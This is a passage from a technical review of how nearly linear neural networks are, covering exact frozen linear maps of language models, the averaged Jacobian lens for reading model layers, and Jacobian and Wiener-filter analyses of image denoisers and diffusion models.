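| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.871 | 1.850 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.852 | 2.642 |

Both lines are exact at 2, but only the tangent stays accurate nearby. At 2.1 the frozen line is off by 0.021 and the tangent by 0.0002. At 2.01, ten times closer, the frozen line's error is about ten times smaller, while the tangent's is roughly a hundred times smaller. The frozen line crosses the curve at 2 at the wrong angle. (It is exact at 0 as well, because both it and Swish pass through the origin.)

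The error of 0.021 at 2.1 is about 1% of the output, but 19% of the change in output between 2 and 2.1. The output rises by 0.109 over that step, while the frozen line predicts a rise of 0.088. Most of the output stays the same over short steps, so a test that compares whole outputs can make a poor local map look good.

Being exact at one input is also very easy. For any function $f$ and any nonzero input $x$, the matrix

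$$A = \frac{f(x)\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

satisfies $Ax = f(x)$, and it has rank 1 unless the output is zero. This works for any function at all, however nonlinear. When the input has more than one number, infinitely many other matrices work too. A frozen map can only be informative because of the rule that picks it out from all the others.

### Golden's exact maps for single prompts

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, gives such a rule for language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector called an embedding. From these it computes an output vector that determines its prediction for the next token. Three kinds of component make the computation nonlinear. In each, Golden freezes one factor at the value it takes for the given prompt:

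| Component | Frozen factor | Factor that still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the scale, computed from the variance | the vector that the scale divides |
| Activation function | the gate, such as sigmoid in Swish | the input that the gate multiplies |
| Attention | the weights on earlier positions | the values that the weights multiply |

Freezing leaves the model's output unchanged. It only affects the calculation of derivatives, in which the software treats the frozen factors as constants. The result, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, is one matrix for each token in the prompt, and the output is

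$$y = \sum_i A_i(x)\,x_i.$$

Each matrix $A_i$ multiplies only its own token's embedding $x_i$, but the entries of $A_i$ depend on the whole prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, an embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has more than nine million entries.

Golden tested the method on the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, in sizes up to Qwen 3 14B, and on several other open models. The matrices reproduced the output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. Multiplying the input by the ordinary Jacobian gave a far larger error.

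The function $f(a,b) = ab$ equals 6 at $(2,3)$, but its Jacobian there is $(3\ \ 2)$, and multiplying that by the input gives 12, because the derivative counts the effect of each factor separately. Freezing $a$ gives the map $(0\ \ 2)$ and freezing $b$ gives $(3\ \ 0)$. Both return 6, but the first assigns the whole output to $b$ and the second assigns it to $a$. Attention multiplies weights by values in the same way. Golden's maps freeze the attention weights, so they show what each position contributed to the output but not how the prompt determined those weights.

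The tiny reconstruction error comes from rounding and does not measure how linear language models are. In the first version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), the relative error was about $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic and $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. It fell because the computer kept more digits. The identity is algebraically exact, and the experiments confirm that the code implements it correctly.

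The low rank of the matrices is a more substantial finding. Golden measures it by the stable rank,

$$\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + \dots}{s_1^2},$$

where $s_1$ is the largest singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, where the first token is only a marker for the beginning of the text. A stable rank of 1.01 means that one direction dominates, though it still leaves room for a hundred others with singular values a hundredth as large. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading directions in Llama 3.2 3B corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side, and to possible next words such as "most" and "first" on the output side.

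These singular values come from the frozen map, which describes how the model computed one output. The ordinary Jacobian describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. The two matrices are the same in a bias-free ReLU denoiser but differ in a transformer, so a low-rank frozen map there does not imply that most small input changes would barely affect the output.

The first version stated that the map reproduces the output only at the prompt for which Golden computed it, "and not in the local neighborhood". The later version repeats this, describes the map as "pointwise" linear and states that the model is not piecewise linear. It also drops "locally linear" from the title, which is an improvement because most readers would take that phrase to mean that the map is accurate near the prompt too.

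Golden argues that the neighbourhood around an input matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and never the points in between. This is reasonable for text, but it does not carry over to diffusion models, whose input moves through image space in small steps as the noise level falls. Even an exact frozen map for a diffusion model would not show whether one linear map applies throughout a neighbourhood of an image.

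Golden reused some maps on new prompts. In a pilot experiment, mixing intermediate-layer matrices from "The Golden Gate" into Qwen 3 8B's processing of "Here is a painting of the" made the model continue with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as evidence that the maps capture meaning, and they may well do so. But a matrix with one dominant direction sends almost any input to nearly the same place, so the experiment can succeed even if the matrix poorly describes how the model handles the new prompt.

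Golden finds maps that change drastically over a short distance, while Skifstad and colleagues find similar Jacobians across a whole layer. These results are compatible because Golden describes frozen maps through an entire model, starting from the embeddings, while Skifstad and colleagues describe true derivatives of single blocks.

### Averaging Jacobians over many prompts

An averaged Jacobian is instead useful for finding what a model does consistently across contexts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) uses one to interpret the intermediate layers of Anthropic's Claude models. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector that every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. An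 older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the vector at an earlier layer, as if all layers used the same coordinates.

The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier vector into the last layer's coordinates. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The translation matrix is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

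where the average runs over prompts, positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The lens then scores tokens by

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

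Gurnee and colleagues averaged Jacobians over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. Each prompt contains 8,256 pairs of positions, so the average covers about eight million Jacobians. With ten prompts, the lens already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, which fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt requires, and averaging keeps the general tendency. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions also affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, then swapped the direction for its choice with the direction for another item. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

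The cost is that the average need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. A quarter-turn to the left and a quarter-turn to the right both preserve length, but their average sends every vector to zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared singular values in four open language models and found that the averaged Jacobians differed markedly from the individual ones. They also worked out which directions survive averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

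$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the response to a small push along $v$. Of the other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1, $\rho_\tau$ measures how well the responses agree across later positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how well they agree across contexts. If a push has a large effect in every context but the effects point in unrelated directions, $\rho_c$ is close to zero and the lens does not detect the effect. In all four models, the lens's leading directions were more consistent than random ones on text that Ostrow and colleagues had held out.

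An averaged Jacobian is a poor tool for studying memorisation. Suppose a network's Jacobian has rank 1 at each of ten copied images, and the ten directions are mutually perpendicular. The average of the ten Jacobians has rank 10, so it doesn't show that each local map has low rank or that the maps differ between images. Both facts are needed to support a regional account of memorisation.

In an independent test on two small versions of GPT-2, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token. The logit lens was better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and clearly better at 22 of 23 layers in the larger one. The remaining layer was practically a tie, with a median rank of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. This is weaker evidence against the Jacobian lens than it sounds, because Gurnee and colleagues also found it the worst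 of the three lenses at next-token prediction. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", since the lens is meant to expose intermediate steps, not the output.

In both versions, the lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens one to five positions ahead. This result is harder to dismiss, because the lens averages over later positions to capture what the model might output next. Still, the test did not cover intermediate concepts that the model leaves out of its output, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each sequence out of the average improved the lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, so a few extreme Jacobians had probably dominated the mean.

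Anthropic also asked for an outside review. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, accepts that the lens is useful but calls the averaged Jacobian a crude approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. Nanda and two colleagues built a lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. They replicated the results with multilingual prompts and typing errors but not those with poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks the failures could reflect mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On questions that needed two facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so that test gave little evidence that the lens had found a separate intermediate step.

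Nanda also explains why a derivative might work better here than a linear map fitted to data. A fitted map learns whatever tends to accompany a concept, including conclusions that the model computes only in later layers. A derivative measures the effect of a very small increase in the concept, too small to set off much further processing. However, the lens then multiplies the averaged derivative by the whole activation, which is not a small change, so the product isn't guaranteed to approximate the model's output. The lens uses it only to rank words.

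### Linearity in the weights and concepts as directions

Two other uses of the word "linear" don't describe how a network's output depends on its input. The first is linearity in the weights. The function $ax^2$ is linear in $a$ but not in $x$, since doubling $a$ doubles the output and doubling $x$ quadruples it. Some theories of very wide networks show that training changes each weight so little that the output is almost linear in the weights, though the same network can be a highly nonlinear function of an image. The second is the averaging of weights across models. Averaging several versions of Stable Diffusion this way often produces a working model, which is evidence about its weights and not about its local maps.

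The other idea is that networks store concepts as directions in their activations, which is the usual view that the Polytope Lens set out to supplement. In some face generators, for example, adding a fixed vector to the internal code puts sunglasses on the face. Adding and scaling don't combine pictures this way when applied to pixels, since averaging the pixels of two photographs gives a double exposure rather than a picture of both subjects side by side. On this view, a network maps its input into a space where adding and scaling vectors makes sense, and then maps the result to an output. Both maps can be strongly nonlinear. People who describe networks as almost linear inside usually mean this intermediate space, and they accept that the map from input to output is nonlinear.

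Skifstad and colleagues rely on both concept directions and tangents. They find a direction for a concept such as toxicity by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another, then use the blocks' Jacobians to predict how a push along it will spread through later layers. A concept could have a clear direction in a layer whose next block is too curved for the prediction to work, or a block could be almost perfectly linear while the concept has no single direction.

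## Tests of local linearity in image denoisers and diffusion models

Most work on the local maps of denoisers examines the Jacobian at single inputs. This shows what a denoiser keeps and removes from one noisy image, but not how far from that image the same map stays accurate. Measuring that requires moving the input by a known distance and comparing the new output with the Jacobian's prediction, which only a few experiments have done.

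### Filters and subspaces in bias-free denoisers

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed every additive constant (bias) from four convolutional denoisers with ReLU units, partly to make them work at noise levels outside the training range. A denoiser trained only on noise up to $\sigma = 10$, on pixel values from 0 to 255, did badly at $\sigma = 90$, while the bias-free version did about as well as the best denoisers at that noise level.

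The change also makes the networks easy to interpret. Since $f(y) = J(y)\,y$, each output pixel is a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, with weights given by one row of the Jacobian. Each row sums to one, so the output pixel is a kind of average, although a few weights are negative. In flat parts of a photograph the average covers a wide area, and next to an edge it stays on one side of the edge. Each row therefore acts as a filter adapted to the image, and these filters widen as the noise increases. The classical Wiener filter also widens with the noise, but it applies the same weights around every pixel.

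*JaRS* (2026) interprets each row sum as the response of one output pixel when every input pixel brightens by the same amount. A sum of one means that the output pixel brightens by that amount too. This interpretation also holds for networks with constants.

Mohan and colleagues then computed singular values for ten images of 40 by 40 pixels at $\sigma = 50$. Most of the 1,600 values were close to zero. The directions with larger values looked like features of the photograph, and the rest looked like noise. Left and right singular vectors nearly coincided, so the Jacobian was close to symmetric, as it is for the best possible denoiser. To count the directions that survive, they used

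$$d = \sum_i s_i^2,$$

which equals the rank when every singular value is 0 or 1. This effective dimension fell roughly as $1/\sigma$.

The noise that gets through has a squared size of about $\sigma^2 d$. In these networks $d$ doubles when $\sigma$ halves, so this error only halves. It would fall to a quarter if the denoiser always kept the same directions. When the noise is lighter, the denoiser keeps more detail, along with some of the noise.

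The kept directions were also nested, with those at low noise containing more than 95% of those at higher noise. Local maps at quite distant inputs, such as the same photograph at $\sigma = 10$ and at $\sigma = 100$, are therefore related, but sharing a subspace is a much weaker condition than sharing a map. Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local", because small changes to the image switch units on or off and so change the matrix.

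### Oscillating patterns

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a bias-free U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, on 100,000 face photographs of 80 by 80 pixels. They then examined the eigenvectors of its Jacobian at a new face with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The eigenvectors, which are also the singular vectors when a matrix is symmetric and non-negative, looked like ripples running along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas. The ripples got finer as the eigenvalues got smaller. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these eigenvectors geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

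The ripples could come from the photographs or from the network, so they tried artificial images for which theory gives the best answer. One set had smooth regions separated by smooth contours. Ripples of this kind are close to optimal there, and the lowest achievable error falls with the noise as

$$\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ measures the smoothness. With $\alpha = 4$, halving the noise divides the error by about three. The trained networks matched the predicted rates.

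Another set contained images of disks that varied in only five ways: the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser for these images keeps five directions and deletes everything else. The network's first five eigenvectors closely matched those directions. But the network also kept ripples around the edge of the disk and in the background, and it kept more of them as the noise fell, so its error was higher than necessary. A further test used faces whose pixels had all been scrambled in the same way. Scrambling loses no information, yet the network denoised these faces much worse than the originals. The local maps evidently reflect the design of the network as well as its training data.

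The same study provided the earlier evidence that two networks with no training images in common can agree once each has been trained on 100,000 images. With that many images, the error was also the same on training images as on new ones at every noise level. Bedroom photographs and a second convolutional design gave similar results.

Similar outputs from the two networks do not guarantee similar Jacobians, so their local maps may differ. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1. Similar outputs also don't require a rich local structure. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar samples from separate halves of a dataset across different architectures, and even from a single linear map fitted to each half.

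### What the missing constants impose

Once the constants are removed, the identity $f(y) = J(y)\,y$ holds even with random weights, so this part of what the studies describe is not a finding about images.

The other findings do not follow from the design, since a bias-free network can have a Jacobian that is full rank and far from symmetric, with rows that ignore edges. Some of the findings also hold in networks that keep their bias terms. Mohan and colleagues wrote an ordinary ReLU denoiser as $f(y) = A_y\,y + b_y$ and measured the size of $b_y$. It was small throughout the range of noise levels used in training, so the linear term accounted for most of the denoising, but it grew very rapidly outside that range. This supports using the bias-free description for ordinary ReLU denoisers at noise levels within the training range. Large diffusion models use smooth activations and attention,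 so they don't split into these two terms in the same way.

An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, also found the ripples in a standard colour U-Net with the usual constants. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) finds them in a denoiser based on sparse coding, which describes each image with a small number of active elements.

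Changing the architecture makes more difference than restoring the constants. An and colleagues ran the same analysis on a diffusion transformer that works directly on pixels and found no ripples. Its eigenvectors were sparse and irregular, and looked much the same with ten training images as with 100,000. A denoiser can still generalise without ripples, since with 1,000 or 10,000 training images the transformer had a smaller gap between training and test quality than a U-Net that needed the same amount of computation.

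They trace the transformer's generalisation to its attention instead. With more training data, each position attended mostly to nearby positions. When they restricted attention in the first six of twelve layers to windows of 3 by 3 to 13 by 13 positions, the gap between training and test quality shrank. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) comments that this line of work found no obvious exploitable regularity in the transformer's eigenvectors. A transformer's Jacobian still describes how the network responds to small changes in its input, but the Jacobian's eigenvectors are harder to interpret than those of a U-Net.

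### Comparing a finite step with the prediction

The most direct test comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, who call their editing method LOCO Edit. Their models shrink the clean image $x_0$ as they add noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and $t$ runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise). Dividing the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the earlier description, with $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$.

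They moved the noisy image a distance $\lambda$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, and compared the network's new estimate of the clean image, $f(x_t + \lambda v)$, with the tangent prediction $f(x_t) + \lambda J v$. The prediction starts from the actual output and adds the Jacobian's change, so it needs no bias-free identity. The models included convolutional and transformer networks:

| Model | Training data | Numbers per image | $t$ |
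|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.71 |
| U-ViT, a transformer | CelebA faces; ImageNet | 12,288 | 0.66 |
| DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model | LAION-5B | 12,288 | 0.69 |

Averaged over 15 samples, the two outputs had nearly the same length and direction in every model, even for a step as long as $\lambda = 40$. The noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of at most $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ on this scale, so the step is at least 72% as long as the noise. For DeepFloyd IF, it is at least 36% as long. Chen and colleagues later added a model trained by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which the network learns a velocity from noise to image.

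They also measured the rank, defined as the number of leading singular values needed to account for about 98% of the sum of squares. Between $t = 0.2$ and $t = 0.7$, the rank was below a tenth of the full dimension in all the models (for CIFAR-10, fewer than 308 of 3,072 directions). It approached the full dimension near pure noise and near the clean image.

The measure of agreement is rather forgiving, though, because it compares whole outputs, as in the SiLU example. Suppose the output has length 50 and the step changes it by 5 in a perpendicular direction. A prediction that missed the change completely would still have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the true output, and a length within 1% of it. A stricter score would divide the error by the size of the actual change:

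$$\frac{\|f(x_t+\lambda v) - f(x_t) - \lambda J v\|}{\|f(x_t+\lambda v) - f(x_t)\|}.$$

The low rank makes the problem worse if the direction is random. If the rank is a tenth of the dimension, a random step of length 40 has a component of length only about 13 in the directions the denoiser responds to. The rest of the step hardly affects the output, so there is little change for the Jacobian to mispredict.

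### Heavy noise makes any denoiser nearly linear

Another difficulty is that the test used heavy noise. On the standard schedule for the CIFAR-10 model, $t = 0.71$ corresponds to a noise level of $\sigma \approx 13$ with pixel values from $-1$ to 1, which completely hides the image. Adding Gaussian noise blurs the probability density of the images, which removes any detail much finer than the noise. The best denoiser depends on this blurred density, so it becomes smoother as the noise grows, whatever the images are.

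Chen and colleagues prove a version of this themselves. They assume that the images lie on several flat, mutually perpendicular subspaces, with a Gaussian distribution on each. The error of the tangent prediction for the best denoiser is then

$$\lambda\,\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,O(\lambda).$$

The fraction is $1/\sigma^2$, so at $\sigma = 13$ it is less than 0.006. They are right to present the theorem as support for the experiment, but the theorem also implies that agreement at heavy noise reveals little about the particular network.

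Even a denoiser that only copies its training set passes at heavy noise. Take two training images that are single numbers, $-1$ and $1$. The empirical denoiser is

$$f_{\mathrm{emp}}(y) = \tanh(y/\sigma^2).$$

At $\sigma = 10$, a step of one noise standard deviation from the midpoint gives an output of 0.0997, and the tangent gives 0.1. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a step of one standard deviation gives 0.964, and the tangent gives 2. The denoiser has fully memorised its training data in both cases, so finding local linearity at heavy noise does not help to tell a memorising region from a generalising one.

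Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison at other noise levels and found that agreement improved towards $t = 1$ and was much worse near $t = 0$. Some of the decline comes from using the same step lengths at every noise level. If the noise in a CIFAR-10 image has standard deviation 0.1, the noise vector has a typical length of about 5.5, and a step of 40 is seven times as long. A denoiser could fail that test and still be nearly linear over the distances that matter at that noise level.

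This objection applies less to the rank measurement, because it extends down to $t = 0.2$. On the same schedule that is $\sigma \approx 0.7$, where a picture is often still recognisable. Mohan and colleagues and Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used fairly light noise, at 0.2 and 0.15 of the pixel range. But these experiments describe the map at a point and don't measure how far from that point the linear approximation holds. The evidence that it holds over long distances comes mostly from noise levels where one would expect it to anyway.

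### Edits along singular vectors

LOCO Edit uses the tangent to edit images. To change a person's eyes, for example, it runs the denoising process in reverse to turn the photograph into a noisy image at $t$ between 0.5 and 0.7. It then computes the Jacobian of the eye region alone and takes one of its leading input directions. It subtracts the part of this direction that would most change the rest of the face, moves the noisy image along what remains, and denoises the result. The method edits the noisy image in a single step and requires no extra training.

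Human judges rated 80% of the edits as successful, meaning that the edit changed the intended feature and left the rest alone. BlendedDiffusion, the best of five alternatives, reached 55% but changed the image less overall. Moving further along a direction strengthened the edit, and moving the opposite way reversed it, up to about 15 units each way.

Directions found on one image also worked on others, with a success rate of 91%, but had almost no effect when the target image lacked the relevant feature. This suggests that the local maps at different faces share directions. However, the faces in these datasets are usually centred, which makes transfer easier.

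A successful edit is weaker evidence of linearity than it looks, because the judges saw the final picture after many more denoising steps, and each step makes the image more plausible. An edit can therefore produce the intended eyes even if the tangent predicted the wrong pixels. The edits do show that the leading directions of the Jacobian correspond to visible features.

### The local map late in generation

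In *The Diffusion Process as a Correlation Machine*, Weitzner, Delbracio and colleagues (2025) examined the last stage of generation, where the heavy-noise objection does not apply. They used a U-Net diffusion model with face photographs and with CIFAR-10. They computed the 300 leading eigenvectors of the Jacobian along the final steps of a generation run and measured the angle between each eigenvector and its counterpart at the finished image.

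They began with a much simpler case, a linear denoiser that projects onto the main directions of variation in noisy data. For a single direction, an existing result gives the average tilt caused by noise, when the noise is light:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sin\theta \approx \frac{\sigma}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of the data along the direction, $d$ is the number of pixels and $n$ is the number of training images. Directions with larger $\lambda$ tilt less and settle earlier, and more training images make all directions more stable. The U-Net behaved similarly. Its leading eigenvectors stayed close to their final directions at noise levels where the weaker ones had already moved away from theirs.

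This evidence suggests that the local map changes gradually along the path an image actually takes, at least in the strongest directions. Changes along that path matter more for generation than changes along a random direction. Weitzner and colleagues also write the network's output as the Jacobian times the input and treat the Jacobian as symmetric. Neither assumption holds exactly for a model with constants and smooth activations, but the angles don't depend on the first, since one can compute the eigenvectors of any Jacobian.

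The angles can also exaggerate how much the map changes, because Weitzner and colleagues match eigenvectors by rank. If two directions with shrinkage factors of 0.90 and 0.91 swap places, both appear to turn by 90 degrees even though the map barely changes. Near-ties like this are likely at the end of generation, where the denoiser keeps almost everything and many factors are close to 1. The leading directions still stayed aligned.

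### Diffusion transformers and flow matching

Newer work studies transformers trained with flow-matching methods. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, compared three such models: the small SiT-S, the large SiT-XL, and a version of SiT-XL with improved training. All three generate ImageNet pictures in a compressed form of 4,096 numbers. Graikos and colleagues estimated each Jacobian from the change in output over a step of length 1, using 100 images at each of 19 noise levels.

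Models that generated better images had larger leading eigenvalues, particularly in the early and middle stages of generation, even though the models' denoising errors were almost indistinguishable. This is a real example of the earlier warning about similar outputs, since two denoisers can perform equally well on average but respond quite differently to small changes. Graikos and colleagues then trained models to respond more strongly along the leading directions and less to irrelevant noise, and both changes improved the generated images.

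Using a finite step of 1 to estimate a derivative doesn't test linearity. The step ranges from under 2% of the typical noise length at the noisiest level to about 31% at the cleanest. A test would need to vary the step and check whether the estimate stays the same. *Causality–Δ* (2026) varies the step for flow-matching models and also compares the results with exact derivatives. It does this to confirm that small steps estimate the Jacobian correctly, so the comparison provides little evidence about longer steps.

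In *Spectral Steering*, Moroncelli, Leanza and Roveda (2026) come closer to the test that Chen and colleagues did not run, because they measure changes in the output. They also follow the input through every remaining denoising step instead of a single pass of the network. A typical request is to brighten one part of a picture while keeping another part fixed. An ordinary gradient step overdoes the changes to which the output is most sensitive. Dividing by the sensitivities, which come from the Jacobian, should correct this. The Jacobian also predicts how much closer the corrected edit will come to the request.

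Moroncelli and colleagues made this prediction before each edit and then ran the generator. Over 8,923 cases from image, audio and robotics models, the predicted and actual improvements had a rank correlation of 0.79. The ratio of largest to smallest singular value, a cruder summary of the same Jacobian, had a correlation of $-0.11$. But they decided which cases counted as local after seeing the results, so the correlation shows that the Jacobian is informative within some range, but a user can't tell from it in advance where that range ends.

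For larger edits, they recomputed the Jacobian partway. When the requested change in Stable Diffusion 1.5 was four times the usual size, the change produced with one Jacobian had a cosine similarity of 0.929 with the request. Recomputing the Jacobian once raised this to 0.996. Filling in missing parts of face photographs needed more recomputation. The standard measure of reconstruction quality rose from 23.7 decibels with one Jacobian to 27.8 with four, which means the squared error was about 2.5 times smaller. Some of the gain is unrelated to curvature, because each correction deliberately falls short in directions where the model responds weakly, and repeating it makes up the shortfall. Even so, one local map comes close to the requested large edit in the Stable Diffusion example, but is clearly less accurate when a whole missing region has to change.

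## How much of a diffusion model a single linear map reproduces

A network can be linear near each input and still use very different linear maps at different inputs. The function $|x|$ is exactly linear on either side of zero, but no single line fits both sides. So even if a denoiser's tangents are accurate, it may not apply roughly the same map to every image. Testing whether it does requires comparing its outputs with those of one fixed linear map for each noise level.

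### The best linear denoiser

Suppose each clean image is a single number, with mean 0 and variance $\lambda$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear denoiser multiplies the noisy number by some factor $w$. Its average squared error is

$$(1-w)^2\lambda + w^2\sigma^2,$$

where the first term is the signal it loses and the second is the noise it lets through. Setting the derivative to zero gives

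$$w = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}.$$

With variance 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the best factor is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. With variance 0.01 and the same noise, it is about 0.04, because the denoiser's input is nearly all noise.

Whole images work the same way once one describes them by their principal components. These are perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ along which the images vary independently, in the sense of having no correlation, with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the calculation applies to each direction separately:

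$$f(y) = \mu + \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}\,\big(u_k\cdot(y-\mu)\big)\,u_k.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean image. This denoiser is the Wiener filter, which applies the same weights around every pixel in the special case where image statistics don't depend on position. Strictly, it is a linear map plus a constant, so its Jacobian is the same at every input.

Li, Dai and Qu (2024) prove in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure* that no denoiser consisting of a linear map plus a constant has a lower error than the Wiener filter, for any data distribution with a finite mean and covariance. If the images are Gaussian, no denoiser of any kind has a lower error, which is why the filter is also called the Gaussian denoiser. The filter uses only the mean and covariance of the data, so a dataset containing $-1$ and $1$ in equal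 numbers has the same Wiener filter as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

The filter is simple enough to solve the whole generation process exactly, as Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, do, extending two shorter papers from 2023. If generation starts at noise level $\sigma_T$, the image's offset from the mean along $u_k$ ends up multiplied by

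$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma_T^2}}.$$

If the data variance along a direction is $\lambda_k = 1$ and the starting noise has standard deviation $\sigma_T = 80$, an offset of 80 in the starting noise becomes an offset of 1 in the image. The estimate along each direction changes fastest when the noise variance is about equal to $\lambda_k$. Layout and background vary a lot between images, so they settle early, while fine textures vary less and settle late. Diffusion models are known to work in this order, and a linear denoiser is evidently enough to produce it.

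### Why every good denoiser approaches it at heavy noise

Even the empirical denoiser, which can only reproduce training images, turns into the Wiener filter when the noise is heavy enough. Wang and Vastola show this by rewriting its weights in terms of distances from the mean image:

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{(y-\mu)\cdot(x_i-\mu)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|x_i-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Let $R$ be the typical distance of a training image from the mean. The first term in the exponent is then about $R/\sigma$ in size, and the second is about $R^2/2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is much larger than $R$, both are small and the second is negligible, so

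$$w_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{(y-\mu)\cdot(x_i-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Averaging the training images with these weights gives $\mu + \Sigma(y-\mu)/\sigma^2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training set. The Wiener filter reduces to the same expression when the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is much larger than the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $\Sigma$, because $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ is then close to $\lambda/\sigma^2$.

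The same argument applies to the population denoiser, with the population's mean and covariance. A network that is well trained at heavy noise must therefore approximate a Wiener filter there, whether it memorises or generalises. In the earlier example with training images $-1$ and $1$, the empirical denoiser returned 0.0997 at $\sigma = 10$, and the Wiener filter returns 0.0990 for the same input. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the empirical denoiser returned 0.964, and the Wiener filter returns 0.4 for the same input.

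The argument applies only to very heavy noise. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of about 0.5, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, then $R$ is about 28. Generation typically starts at $\sigma = 80$, so $\sigma$ is well above $R$ only at the very beginning.

### How far the formula follows trained networks

The resemblance lasts much longer in trained networks. Wang and Vastola compared the scores of three existing diffusion models, for CIFAR-10, human faces and animal faces, with the score that the Wiener filter implies. At noise levels above 1.08, the Wiener filter's score accounted for more than 99% of the squared size of the network's score.

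That figure overstates how closely the linear map reproduces the denoised image. The score is $(f(y)-y)/\sigma^2$, and both sides of the comparison subtract the same $y$, which is much larger than the denoised image. With 1% unexplained, the two denoised images can therefore differ by about $0.1\sigma$ per pixel. At $\sigma = 1.08$ that is 0.11, or roughly a fifth of the standard deviation of a typical pixel. The test inputs were also pure noise rather than noisy images.

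Comparing whole generation runs is a better test, because it uses the inputs the model receives during sampling and lets errors build up. Wang and Vastola started the network and the Wiener filter formula from the same noise. Their paths stayed close, with a mean squared difference below 0.01, until $\sigma$ fell to about 1.9 for CIFAR-10 and about 4.4 for both face datasets. The empirical denoiser's path left the network's much earlier, once $\sigma$ fell below about 15. Between these noise levels, the networks stay near the Wiener filter but the empirical denoiser does not, so the heavy-noise limit alone can't explain the agreement. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the networks learned something close to a linear map.

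When the sampler uses the formula through to the final step, the image has much the same colours, background, layout and shading as the network's image, but different edges and textures.

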